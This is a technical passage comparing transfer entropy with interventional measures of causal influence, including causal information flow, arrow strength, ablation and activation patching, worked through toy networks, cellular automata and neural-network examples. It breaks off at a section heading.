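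The same method suits artificial networks, because a researcher can run as many input sequences as needed and pair the source's series from one with the target's from another. Trends that recur in every sequence, such as start-up effects, remain in the surrogates, so they do not count as transfer. But the pairing also breaks the link between two units that respond to the same text. A transfer entropy well above the surrogate values therefore shows that the units are related within a sequence, and the shared input may be the reason.

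Kirkley proposes a measure that needs no surrogates. It subtracts the description length of the table of counts, which is larger when the source is included. If the result is negative, the source's history does not improve prediction enough to offset the longer description.

### Testing many pairs

A network of 1,000 units has 999,000 ordered pairs. If none of them were related, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false links. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00000005. Reaching that threshold with surrogates would take about 20 million per pair, so large networks need either a formula, such as the chi-squared distribution, or a less strict correction.

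The choice changes the result even in small networks. Kirkley analysed hourly air quality at 18 stations in Hong Kong, which form 306 ordered pairs. An uncorrected test at 5% found 93 links, the Bonferroni correction left 32, and Kirkley's own measure found 20. The figure of 32 is uncertain because the corrected threshold is about 0.00016, and the 1,000 shuffles Kirkley used per pair cannot resolve probabilities below about 0.001.

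Trying several delays and keeping the best one is also multiple testing. The study of fish corrected for all 50 delays it tried.

To find out whether one layer or region is related to another, a researcher can test the number of links between them instead of each link. Walker and Newhall do this for two regions of 25 neurons. Of the 625 pairs from one region to the other, about 31 should pass a 5% test by chance, and they set the critical value for the number of links at 40. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which would not be true for units with a shared input.

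### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a transfer entropy value only if the paper also gives:

- the time index, both history lengths, any delay, and whether the source's present value is included
- everything in the condition, including other units and the network's input
- the source of randomness: which inputs in which order, how the model chose tokens, and any noise
- the numerical precision and the bins or noise level, with results for at least one other setting
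- the estimator, the number of steps or runs, and the base of the logarithm
- the average surrogate value next to the raw estimate, how the researchers made the surrogates, and how many pairs and delays they tested

If the estimate keeps rising as the bins narrow and the recording grows, even after the surrogate average is subtracted, the true value may be infinite. The estimate can still show that a dependence exists, but the number of bits depends on the bin width and recording length as much as on the network.

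## Causal influence as the effect of an intervention

Even a perfectly estimated transfer entropy describes only the activations a network produces when nobody interferes with it. Interventional influence is the change in the target's distribution when somebody sets the source from outside. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) expresses this influence in bits, which makes it directly comparable with measures of prediction.

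### Causal information flow

For each setting x of the source, the target has a distribution p(y | do(x)). Causal information flow measures how far these distributions lie from their average, with each setting weighted by how often X takes that value naturally:

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

An experimenter could measure the information flow from X to Y by repeatedly drawing a random value from X's natural distribution, setting X to that value regardless of the network's input, and recording Y. The flow is the mutual information between the drawn values and the recorded values of Y.

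The three arrangements of two binary units in the first section produce the same frequencies, and therefore the same mutual information of 0.31 bits. The flow from X to Y is also 0.31 bits when X drives Y, but it is zero when Y drives X or a hidden unit drives both.

Transfer entropy conditions on other variables by observing them. Ay and Polani instead impose them, which means setting them too:

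I(X→Y | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x | do(z)) p(y | do(x, z)) log₂ [p(y | do(x, z)) / Σ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′, z))]

Setting Z by intervention stops it from responding to X, so X can no longer affect Y through Z. The flow from X to Y measures the total effect of X on Y when no units are set, and only the direct effect when all other units are set. Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits. Z copies the first bit directly from X and the second from Y, which copied it from X. The total flow from X to Z is 2 bits, and the flow when Y is set is 1 bit.

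### The diamond network

Setting a unit's value by intervention can also increase the information flow. In Ay and Polani's diamond network, W is a coin toss, X and Y both copy W, and Z is the XOR of X and Y, which is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Without an intervention, X and Y are always equal, so Z is always 0.

| Source and target | Other unit | Mutual information, other unit observed | Causal information flow, other unit imposed |
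|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | none | 1 bit | 0 |
| X and Y | W | 0 | 0 |
| W and Z | none | 0 | 0 |
| W and Z | Y | 0 | 1 bit |

X and Y share one bit of information because both copy W, but setting X does nothing to Y. W and Z share no information because Z never varies. If an experimenter holds Y at 0, however, X still copies W and Z becomes equal to W, so the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. Ay and Polani prove that a positive flow requires a path of arrows from source to target that avoids the imposed units, such as the path here from W through X to Z.

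An intervention can have an effect even when the flow is zero. If an experimenter sets X to 0, Y continues to copy W, and Z changes from a constant to a coin toss. Setting X to 1 has the same result. The total flow from X to Z is zero because the formula compares the settings with one another, not with the undisturbed network.

### One distribution, two answers

Ay and Polani's next example keeps W, X and Y as they are and gives Z one of two mechanisms:

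- Z copies X.
- Z copies X when X and Y agree, and tosses a coin when they differ.

X and Y always agree, so both mechanisms produce the same observations: all four units are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. With Y imposed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit under the first mechanism. Under the second, when Y is held at 0, Z is 0 whenever X is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever X is 1. Z is then 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing X reduces this to 0.5 bits, so the flow is 0.31 bits.

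Observation can't distinguish between 1 and 0.31, even if we know which units feed which, because the two mechanisms differ only in how Z responds to a combination of inputs that never occurs. A researcher with access to the network can produce that combination and see how Z responds.

### Weighting the settings

Causal information flow also depends on how often the source takes each value. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a lottery. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, but so few people win that the lottery and spending share almost no information. If a source unit is on for one input in a thousand and the target copies it exactly, the flow is only 0.011 bits. If the source were set to be on half the time, the flow would be 1 bit.

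The natural weights measure how much the source contributes to the target's ordinary variation, and equal weights measure how much it could contribute. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) lets the researcher choose the weights. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses the weights with the highest entropy, which are equal for a unit with finitely many values, and lists its reliance on them as a limitation. Schamberg and colleagues propose measures for the effect of a particular value, such as winning.

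### Cutting an arrow

Ay and Polani intervene on units. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, intervene on the connection between two units, as if it were a wire. They cut the arrow from X to Y and feed Y an independent copy of X, which has the same frequencies as X but no relation to anything else in the network. Every other unit still receives the real X. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If Z stands for all the other units that feed Y, this comes to

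C(X→Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z)]

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) has almost the same formula as the causal strength, with p(x′ | z) in place of p(x′). It measures how much information about Y is lost by ignoring X when Z is known, and Z can still be used to guess X. Cutting the arrow instead gives Y an input drawn from p(x′), independently of Z. In the diamond network, Y reveals X completely, so ignoring the arrow from X to Z loses no information, and I(X;Z|Y) is 0. Cutting that arrow turns Z into a coin toss, and the arrow's strength is 1 bit.

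Janzing and colleagues propose five postulates that they consider natural for a measure of causal strength, and prove that theirs satisfies them:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them is still compatible with the observed distribution.
- If the whole graph is X→Y, the strength equals the mutual information.
- The strength depends only on how the target responds to the units that feed it, and on the joint distribution of those units.
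- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between source and target, given the other units that feed the target.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of the set.

For two series, the method cuts every arrow from the source's past to the target's next value. The fourth postulate implies that, in a system of only two units with independent noise, transfer entropy cannot exceed the resulting strength if the target's history includes all of its past values that affect the next one. Janzing and colleagues draw a separate independent copy of each past value of the source. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) instead copies the source's past as a block, because successive values are often strongly correlated.

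### The objection to causal information flow

Janzing and colleagues argue that causal information flow violates their postulates whether or not the researcher imposes values on the other units. In their example, Z is a coin toss, X copies Z with some errors, and Y is the XOR of X and Z. The table uses an error rate of 10% and adds a second case with the same joint distribution, in which X is the coin toss and Z copies X with errors.

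| Measure, in bits | X copies Z | Z copies X |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information I(X;Y\|Z) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Total flow from X to Y | 0 | 0 |
| Flow from X to Y with Z imposed | 0.47 | 1 |
| Strength of the arrow from X to Y | 1 | 1 |

The total flow is zero even though Y depends on X for every value of Z, which violates the first and fourth postulates. The flow with Z imposed violates the third postulate because it depends on which of the two sources copies the other, although Y responds to them in the same way in both cases. If X copied Z without errors, this flow would be zero, because setting Z would also fix X.

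The objection applies only when the goal is to measure how strong a connection is. A researcher may instead want to know what would happen to Y if X changed, and a measure that satisfies the postulates can be wrong about this. Schamberg and colleagues discuss a birth control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk. But the fifth postulate requires the set of arrows to have a positive strength if any one of them does. Janzing and colleagues themselves say the right measure may depend on its purpose.

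The strength of a set of arrows also need not equal the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose three units copy the same fair bit and a fourth takes the majority vote. Cutting one of the three arrows into the fourth unit changes nothing, because the other two inputs still agree and form a majority, so each arrow alone has a strength of 0. Any two of the arrows together have a strength of 0.42 bits, and all three have a strength of 1 bit. In the diamond network, by contrast, each arrow into Z has a strength of 1 bit, and the two together also have a strength of 1 bit.

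### Leaving the network undisturbed

Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, questions how well any interventional measure describes an undisturbed system. Ay's alternative keeps the observed distribution but ignores differences in a source that do not affect the target. Suppose X and Y are always equal and Z copies Y. Ordinary mutual information can credit X with all the information about Z, leaving Y with none. Ay's measure first groups values of X that have the same effect on Z for every value of Y. Here all values of X fall into one group, so X receives no credit and Y receives all of it.

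The two contributions still add up to the total information about Z, which interventional flows generally do not. The grouping depends on how Z would respond to combinations of X and Y that never occur, so observation alone can't determine it either. Ay's version covers only networks with a single output, and its values can jump. If Z copied X instead of Y once in a million steps, X's contribution would rise from zero to 1 bit. Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so the grouping would often have no effect.

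Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, intervene on a unit by redrawing only its random component, leaving its response to its inputs intact. This separates what the unit adds from what it passes on. If one unit copies a coin toss and a second unit copies the first, the causal information flow between the two units is 1 bit, but the first unit's own contribution is zero. A hidden unit that computes a fixed function has no random component, so in most artificial networks this method would attribute everything to the network's input.

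### Ablation and activation patching

A researcher can intervene directly in an artificial network, because the program that computes the activations can also overwrite them. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, such as zero, to test how the network behaves without that unit.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In a standard test, the language model GPT-2 must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher can run a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, copy one attention head's activation from that run into the first, and record how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reverse, in which the researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and checks whether the correct behaviour returns.

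Researchers also use patching to test a circuit, which is a set of components that supposedly carries out a task. In *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), the components inside the circuit keep their activations from the clean input, and all the others take theirs from the counterfactual input. The score is the share of the original performance that survives:

(patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

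A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the clean behaviour, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the counterfactual run.

Patching a unit changes what every later unit receives from it. Path patching changes the value only along chosen routes. If W is 0 in the diamond network and X alone receives a 1 in its place, X becomes 1, Y stays at 0, and Z changes to 1. If Y also receives the 1, Z stays at 0. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, provides the theory behind this method by defining the effect along a restricted set of paths without holding the variables on other paths constant. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses "path patching" differently, to mean replacing a head's activation as a whole.

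Path patching can carry out Janzing and colleagues' thought experiment. The researcher cuts the arrow from X to Y by replacing what Y receives from X with X's activation on a randomly chosen input and changing nothing else. Most patching experiments then report the change in the model's output scores instead of a divergence in bits. This avoids infinite values, since arrow strength, like transfer entropy, can be infinite for continuous activations without noise.

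### The replacement value

An ablation result depends on what replaces the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the main replacements and points out that zero has no special meaning in a model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats the replacement rule as something a circuit test has to specify.

| Method | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | May be far from any ordinary activation |
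| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a set of inputs | May be a value the unit never takes |
| Resample ablation | The unit's activation on another input | May not fit the rest of the current run |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least harm to the model's performance | Has to be found by optimisation |

Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on every input, and later units rely on this constant. Zero ablation could ruin the network's output, while mean ablation would change nothing. The causal information flow from the unit is zero, because a source that never varies cannot explain variation in the target. The zero ablation result is still correct, but it tests whether the network needs the constant.

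### States the network never visits

Replacing a neuron's activation with a value it naturally takes can still produce an unnatural combination of activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found such departures in practice with three common intervention methods.

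A departure from natural activations can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small classifier with three hidden neurons and shifted its activations from class B towards class A by adding the average difference between the classes. The classification changed to A, but for one of the two class B inputs it changed only because the shift activated a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. The experiment would seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though no real example of class A activates that neuron.

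The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is designed to detect such cases by measuring how far a patched activation lies from the component's usual distribution, allowing for correlations. By default, it flags distances above 2. For a Gaussian activation with 64 coordinates, the typical distance is about 8, so without rescaling this threshold would flag almost every ordinary activation too. Checking components one at a time also misses unnatural combinations. In the diamond network, X = 0 and Y = 1 are both ordinary values but never occur together.

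Unvisited states matter for a question about the network's mechanism, but not for one about what the network does on its own. They account for the entire difference between 1 and 0.31 bits in Ay and Polani's second example.

### Compensation by other units

Ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant. In the GPT-2 test, three attention heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

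Ablating a backup head alone has no effect if the head is inactive in the intact model, so this test can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method using only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

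Holding the backups at their original activations while removing the main heads prevents the compensation, and the model's preference for the correct name falls sharply. This resembles imposing the other units in Ay and Polani's measure, except that each backup keeps the value it had on the same input. If the backups are free to change, the experiment measures how well the network performs without the three heads, which can be very different from how much those heads contribute when they are intact.

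## Where prediction and intervention disagree

According to *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), prediction and causal effect "are not generally interchangeable". A recurrent network of four binary units is enough to make them disagree completely. At every step:

- Z emits a new fair bit.
- W and X each copy Z's last value.
- Y copies W's last value.

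A bit that Z sends at step 1 reaches W and X at step 2, and Y at step 3. No connection runs from X to Y.

With k = l = 1, Y's next value has 1 bit of uncertainty given its past, because each value comes from a separate coin toss. X always equals W, and Y's next value is a copy of W's current one, so knowing X removes all the uncertainty. T(X→Y) is therefore 1 bit, and longer histories don't change it. But if an experimenter sets X to 0 or 1, Y still copies W, so the causal information flow from X to Y is zero. The flow from W to Y is 1 bit. T(W→Y) is also 1 bit, so transfer entropy doesn't distinguish W, which controls Y, from X, which has no effect on it.

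### Conditioning on a copy

The usual remedy is to condition on the other units. But the last values of W and X each determine Y's next value, so T(X→Y | W) and T(W→Y | X) are both zero. Zero is the right answer for X but not for W, which is the true cause. A researcher who tested each unit while conditioning on all the others would find that none of them influences Y.

No observational measure can show that Y copies W rather than X, because the recording would be the same if Y copied X. Williams and Beer point out that, in general, when several sources carry the same information, the apparent influence may come from any one of them, and only interventions can determine which. Here, one experiment is enough. The researcher sets W to 0 and X to 1, a combination that never occurs without intervention, and checks which one Y copies.

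Now suppose X makes an error in 5% of its copies, while W stays exact. X then predicts Y correctly 95% of the time, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, so T(X→Y) is 0.714 bits. The conditional values are 0.286 bits for W and zero for X, which correctly points to W as the source. But 0.286 bits greatly understates W's influence, which is still 1 bit.

Janzing and colleagues proved that the strength of an arrow equals the conditional mutual information plus a nonnegative term. This term accounts for the difference, and it is large when the other units already predict the source well. For the arrow from W to Y, it is 0.714 bits, which equals the amount that X can predict about Y.

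W's conditional value shrinks as X becomes more accurate. If X makes one error per thousand steps, the value is 0.011 bits. A recording of 250 steps then has a 78% chance of containing no errors, in which case the estimate is zero.

Conditioning can also lead a researcher to pick the wrong source. Suppose W and X both copy exactly, but the researcher's record of W is wrong in 5% of steps, perhaps because the threshold for recording W as "on" differs slightly from the level at which Y responds. X is then a better guide to W than the record of W is. The conditional transfer entropy to Y is 0.286 bits from X and zero from W.

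| Version of the network | Source | Transfer entropy to Y | Given the other copy | Causal information flow to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies exact | W | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both copies exact | X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X has 5% errors | W | 1 | 0.286 | 1 |
| X has 5% errors | X | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| The record of W has 5% errors | W | 0.714 | 0 | 1 |
| The record of W has 5% errors | X | 1 | 0.286 | 0 |

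### Transmission or a shared source?

Schreiber designed transfer entropy to ignore correlations that come from a common history or common input signals. *C03 — Transfer Entropy* makes a similar claim about transformers. If two attention heads are correlated because both read the same position in the residual stream, transfer entropy is supposed to identify which head informs the other.

The claim holds for W and X. They are always equal, so they share 1 bit within each step. Neither unit's past helps predict the other, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. According to the page's guide to reading the values, this pattern indicates a common cause, which is correct here.

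The claim fails for X and Y, which also share only Z's signal. T(X→Y) is 1 bit, as it was between the two attention heads that copied the same bit in different layers, and T(Y→X) is zero. This pair differs from W and X only in timing. Z's bit reaches W and X at the same time, but it reaches X one step before Y. If X instead received each bit three steps after Z emitted it, Y would receive it first. Transfer entropy would then be 1 bit from Y to X and zero from X to Y, although neither would still have any influence on the other.

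Conditioning on the common driver, as Schreiber suggested, removes the false source X only if it includes enough of the driver's history. Schreiber's version adds only the driver's current value, but Y's next value depends on the bit Z emitted one step before that, so conditioning on Zₜ alone leaves T(X→Y | Z) at 1 bit. Conditioning on Z's last two values lowers it to zero, but it also lowers T(W→Y | Z) to zero for the true source W, because W is a copy of Z.

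### Indirect chains

Z influences Y through W, with a delay of two steps. T(Z→Y) is zero for l = 1 and 1 bit for l = 2. Setting Z also changes Y two steps later, so prediction and intervention agree that Z influences Y. The transfer entropy is misleading only if we read it as evidence of a direct connection.

Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, simulated a similar chain of three units with continuous values. The rule for a unit with one input was

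xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε) f(xₜ) + ε f(yₜ), with f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

where x is the unit's own value, y is its neighbour's and ε is the coupling strength. Without coupling, each unit's series is chaotic. At coupling strengths between 0.2 and 0.4, transfer entropy from the first unit to the last was positive. Once Sun and Bollt conditioned on the middle unit, it was close to zero.

A conditional transfer entropy of zero does not distinguish an indirect cause from a unit with no influence. In the four-unit network, T(Z→Y | W) and T(X→Y | W) are both zero, but setting Z changes Y and setting X does not. To confirm that Z acts only through W, an experimenter can set Z while holding W fixed and check that Y stays the same.

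### Units that copy each other

Transfer entropy can also miss a strong influence. Ay and Polani gave the standard example, in which two units, X and Y, each copy the other's last value. Suppose the starting values are independent coin tosses and the probabilities are estimated over many runs. With k = 1, transfer entropy is 1 bit in each direction. With k = 2, it is zero in both, because Y's next value is X's current value, which X copied from Y one step earlier, so Y's own past predicts it perfectly.

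Setting X still changes Y at the next step, and the new value then passes back and forth for the rest of the run. The causal information flow from X's current value to Y's next one is 1 bit if the experimenter leaves Y's earlier values alone. Setting all of those earlier values would also fix the value X copies, so the flow would be zero.

In Ay and Polani's version, the two units start with opposite values, so each alternates between 0 and 1. Two unconnected units that each invert their own last value would produce the same recording. Janzing and colleagues call the example "somewhat unfair", since no analysis of the recording could reveal the influence. They add errors to the copying, which makes the connections detectable because an error in X appears in Y one step later, whereas an error in an unconnected unit would affect only that unit's own series.

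If each copy fails with probability ε, and h(ε) is the entropy of a unit that is on with probability ε, then for k of at least 2

T(X→Y) = h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε)

and the strength of the arrow is 1 − h(ε).

| Error rate | Transfer entropy, bits | Strength of the arrow, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 12% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Reducing the error rate from 12% to 1% nearly doubles the strength of the arrow from X to Y but cuts the transfer entropy by more than two-thirds. Given Y's past, X only provides information about whether an error occurred when X copied Y, so it adds less as these errors become rarer.

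The difference can grow without limit for continuous values. Janzing and colleagues set each of two units, X and Y, to √(1 − ε²) times the other's last value, plus Gaussian noise with variance ε², so each unit's variance stays at 1. The strength of the arrow from X to Y is log₂(1/ε) bits, or 10 bits at the lowest noise level they tried. Transfer entropy approaches only 0.5 bits as ε shrinks, because knowing X's last value just halves the variance of the prediction error for Y, from about 2ε² to ε².

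When the two binary units copy each other with errors, transfer entropy between them is positive in both directions. The guide in *C03 — Transfer Entropy* attributes this pattern to a shared input or confounding, but here the units influence each other directly.

A shorter history does not solve the problem. Suppose a third unit, V, copies X and sends nothing back. With k = 1, T(Y→X) is correctly 1 bit, but T(V→X) is also 1 bit, even though V does not influence X. This happens because V holds X's previous value, which Y is about to return to X. With k = 2, both transfer entropies are zero, so the measure misses Y's influence. Conditioning each one on the other source with k = 1 also gives zero for both, because Y and V are copies of each other.

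Sun and Bollt found a false source of this kind in a network of continuous units, using history lengths k = l = 1. One unit's next value depended almost entirely on a neighbour's value rather than its own. Transfer entropy from a third unit to this one was positive, even though the third unit had no direct or indirect influence on it. The transfer entropy was close to zero when they also conditioned on the neighbour.

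Strong coupling in one direction can also hide an influence. In Sun and Bollt's example of two units with one-way coupling, transfer entropy in the direction of the coupling was positive at strengths below 0.5. At higher strengths, the units synchronised, so their series were identical and transfer entropy fell to zero. Sun and Bollt conclude that no measure can then detect the coupling, which is true of measures that depend only on the recording. But an experimenter who moved the source away from the shared value would generally see the target's next value change.

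### The size of an effect

Even when transfer entropy identifies the right source, its size can mislead about the effect of an intervention. Suppose that yₜ₊₁ = xₜ + noise, where x is white noise with variance 1. The connection has a weight of 1, so raising x by 1 raises the next y by 1 on average, whatever the noise level. If the noise has a variance of 1, transfer entropy is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. If the variance is 0.01, it is ½ log₂ 101 = 3.33 bits.

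Ranking connections by transfer entropy can reverse their order by causal effect. A connection with a weight of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.0001 has a transfer entropy of 3.33 bits, while one with a weight of 1 and a noise variance of 1 has 0.5 bits. Yet the same change in the source moves the second connection's target ten times as far.

The disagreement in these examples comes from measuring an effect in bits, which compares it with the background noise instead of expressing it in the target's own units. It doesn't come from the difference between observing and intervening, because causal information flow gives the same numbers. Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues (2025), in *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data*, use a measure that keeps the target's units. They change the source slightly, follow the target with and without the change, average the difference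 over many repetitions, and divide by the size of the change. The result, called the response, is 1 here at either noise level.

The response can also show how long an effect lasts. Let the target keep a fraction b of its own last value:

yₜ₊₁ = b·yₜ + xₜ + noise

Transfer entropy is the same for every b, because someone who knows y's past can subtract b·yₜ before predicting the next value. It is 0.5 bits when the noise variance is 1. But a single increase of 1 in x raises y by 1, then by b, then by b², and so on. These effects add up to 1/(1 − b), which is 1 for b = 0 and 10 for b = 0.9.

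Stokes and Purdon (2017) criticised Granger causality, the linear counterpart of transfer entropy, for this insensitivity to the receiver's own dynamics. They argued that neuroscientists want to know which mechanisms produce an observed effect. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that the insensitivity was already known and is a fault only if one expects the measure to describe mechanisms. They regard it as an effect size for directed information flow, useful for exploring data without a detailed model of the circuit. This defends the measure as a summary of prediction, but a researcher still cannot tell from a value of 0.5 bits whether a push to the source will fade in one step or persist for dozens.

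In *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength*, Runge, Heitzig and colleagues (2012) raise a different objection to transfer entropy. In their linear Gaussian model, the transfer entropy between two units changes with the source's dependence on its own past and with its connection to a further unit, even if the connection between the two stays the same. Their alternative, momentary information transfer, conditions on everything that feeds the source and everything else that feeds the target. In the linear model, it depends only on the weight of the connection and the variances of the two units' own noise.

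Momentary information transfer still depends on noise. For a hidden unit that computes a fixed function, the transfer is zero however large the weights are, because the inputs being conditioned on already determine the unit's value.

Sometimes a recording is enough to calculate the response. Chibbaro and colleagues explain that in a linear network whose next state depends only on the present one and fresh noise, the matrix of responses after t steps is

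R(t) = C(t) C(0)⁻¹

where C(t) holds the covariances between all units at one step and all units t steps earlier. The researcher must record every unit, and C(0) must have an inverse. It has none in the four-unit network with exact copies, because W and X have identical rows in C(0). The formula breaks down where the recording cannot distinguish the two sources.

### Rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko compared transfer entropy with causal information flow in rule 54, a cellular automaton of the same kind as rule 110. A cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1, and otherwise keeps its value.

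Lizier and Prokopenko measured how much each cell's left neighbour influenced that cell at the next step. To calculate the causal information flow, they imposed the values of the cell itself and its right neighbour.

| Measure | Average, bits |
|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy, k = 16 | 0.080 |
| Conditional transfer entropy given the right neighbour, k = 16 | 0.193 |
| Causal information flow | 0.523 |
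| Conditional transfer entropy given the right neighbour, k = 1 | 0.521 |

The flow of about half a bit fits the rule, since the left neighbour makes a difference only when the right one is 0, which happens about half the time.

Most of the row settles into a periodic background, in which some cells alternate between 0 and 1 and others repeat 0, 0, 1, 1. With k = 16, transfer entropy in the background was close to zero, because each cell's own past predicts its next value. Causal information flow was substantial, because changing a neighbour would often change the cell. A binary cell that used only its own last value could not produce the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, so the cells that repeat it must store information in their neighbours and retrieve it later, much like the two units that copy each other.

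Gliders, which also occur in rule 54, produced the opposite contrast. Transfer entropy was high in the direction of a glider's motion, with single-step values of up to 7.93 bits for the apparent version and 9.22 bits for the conditional version. Causal information flow was no higher in the gliders than in the background, and its single-step values never exceeded 1.07 bits. The cells follow the same rule everywhere, so setting a neighbour's state has similar effects in gliders and in the background. Transfer entropy is higher in a glider only because the cell's own past does not predict the glider's arrival.

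Lizier and Prokopenko consider both measures correct because they capture different things. Causal information flow describes what would happen if somebody changed a cell. Transfer entropy describes where a cell's behaviour departs from what its own history predicts, which they regard as closer to the usual idea of information transfer. On this view, neither the zero transfer entropy in the background nor the ordinary causal flow in the gliders is an error. But their view doesn't justify using transfer entropy with a long history to find connections, because that would miss most of the influence in the background.

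They also measured apparent transfer entropy from the cell two places to the left. No influence can travel that far in one step, but the results looked much like those for the immediate neighbour, with single-step values of up to 6 bits. This is because the distant cell is correlated with the immediate neighbour, which does have an influence, just as X is correlated with W in the four-unit network. Causal information flow from the distant cell was zero, and so was conditional transfer entropy once the condition included the cells in between.

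Lizier and Prokopenko attribute the two-cell result to a misuse of transfer entropy, not a flaw in it. In their view, only transfer entropy from a known cause counts as information transfer, so researchers should establish causes first, by intervention if possible. This restriction makes the measure consistent but rules out the common practice of using apparent transfer entropy to discover causes.

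The close match between 0.521 and 0.523 bits suggests that researchers who cannot intervene can use transfer entropy with k = 1 as a partial substitute for the flow. With k = 1, it conditions on exactly the other values that feed the cell, so its calculation closely resembles the flow's. A longer history adds values that predict the cell without acting on it directly. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend conditioning on all the other units that feed the target, but only on those of the target's own past values that directly affect its next one.

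Following this advice requires already knowing the connections. In the four-unit network with exact copies, W is Y's only input, so T(W→Y) should not be conditioned on any other unit. It is then 1 bit, which equals the flow. Conditioning on X lowers it to zero.

The substitute also fails if the recording lacks an important combination of values. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If the recording never contains that combination without some other cause of fire, transfer entropy cannot link the short circuit to the fire. They had a similar problem with the causal information flow for the cell two places away. Rule 54 doesn't produce all the combinations needed to estimate it from observations, so they had to use their knowledge of the rule.

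### A hidden driver in a molecular model

Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* that an unrecorded driver can also distort how long an influence appears to last. They first simulated tryptophan, an amino acid, in water. During the first 100 picoseconds, transfer entropy between two of the molecule's rotation angles ran almost entirely in one direction. They attribute this to the source angle having three stable positions and the target angle having two, which makes the source more informative about the molecule's state.

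In a model with three states, A, B and C, X identifies the state exactly, while Y indicates only whether it is C. Y adds nothing to what X reveals about the future, so T(Y→X) is zero, but T(X→Y) is positive. Del Tatto and colleagues treat Y as a function of X and therefore see a causal link within the same time step. But two unconnected units that each received the state directly would give the same values, and setting one would not affect the other.

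The comparison of transfer entropy with interventions used two further models instead of the tryptophan simulation. In each model, X, Y and a third variable move at random in a landscape whose valleys represent stable states. Transfer entropy is calculated from X and Y alone. The two landscapes look the same when only X and Y are observed, with X distinguishing three valleys and Y distinguishing two.

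In one model, the third variable, Z, has no bearing on which valley the system is in. Transfer entropy ran from X to Y, and interventions showed influence in the same direction. Setting X to one of two distant values had a lasting effect on Y, while setting Y had only a brief effect on X.

In the other model, Z separates off a fourth valley that lies behind a higher barrier and does not show up in X. Transfer entropy showed much the same one-way pattern as before, but setting X now affected Y for a much shorter time than the transfer entropy suggested. Setting Z had a long-lasting effect on both X and Y, so Z was a common driver of the two over long periods. X still influenced Y in this model, but most of the lasting transfer entropy came from Z.

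Del Tatto and colleagues conclude that a one-way transfer is necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. The hidden driver supports their claim that it is not sufficient. But calling it necessary is too strong, because two units that copy each other without errors influence each other and still have zero transfer entropy in both directions.

They did not run the same test on tryptophan. Its rotation angles depend on some of the same atoms, so changing one angle without disturbing another may be physically impossible.

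## Influence that two units exert only together

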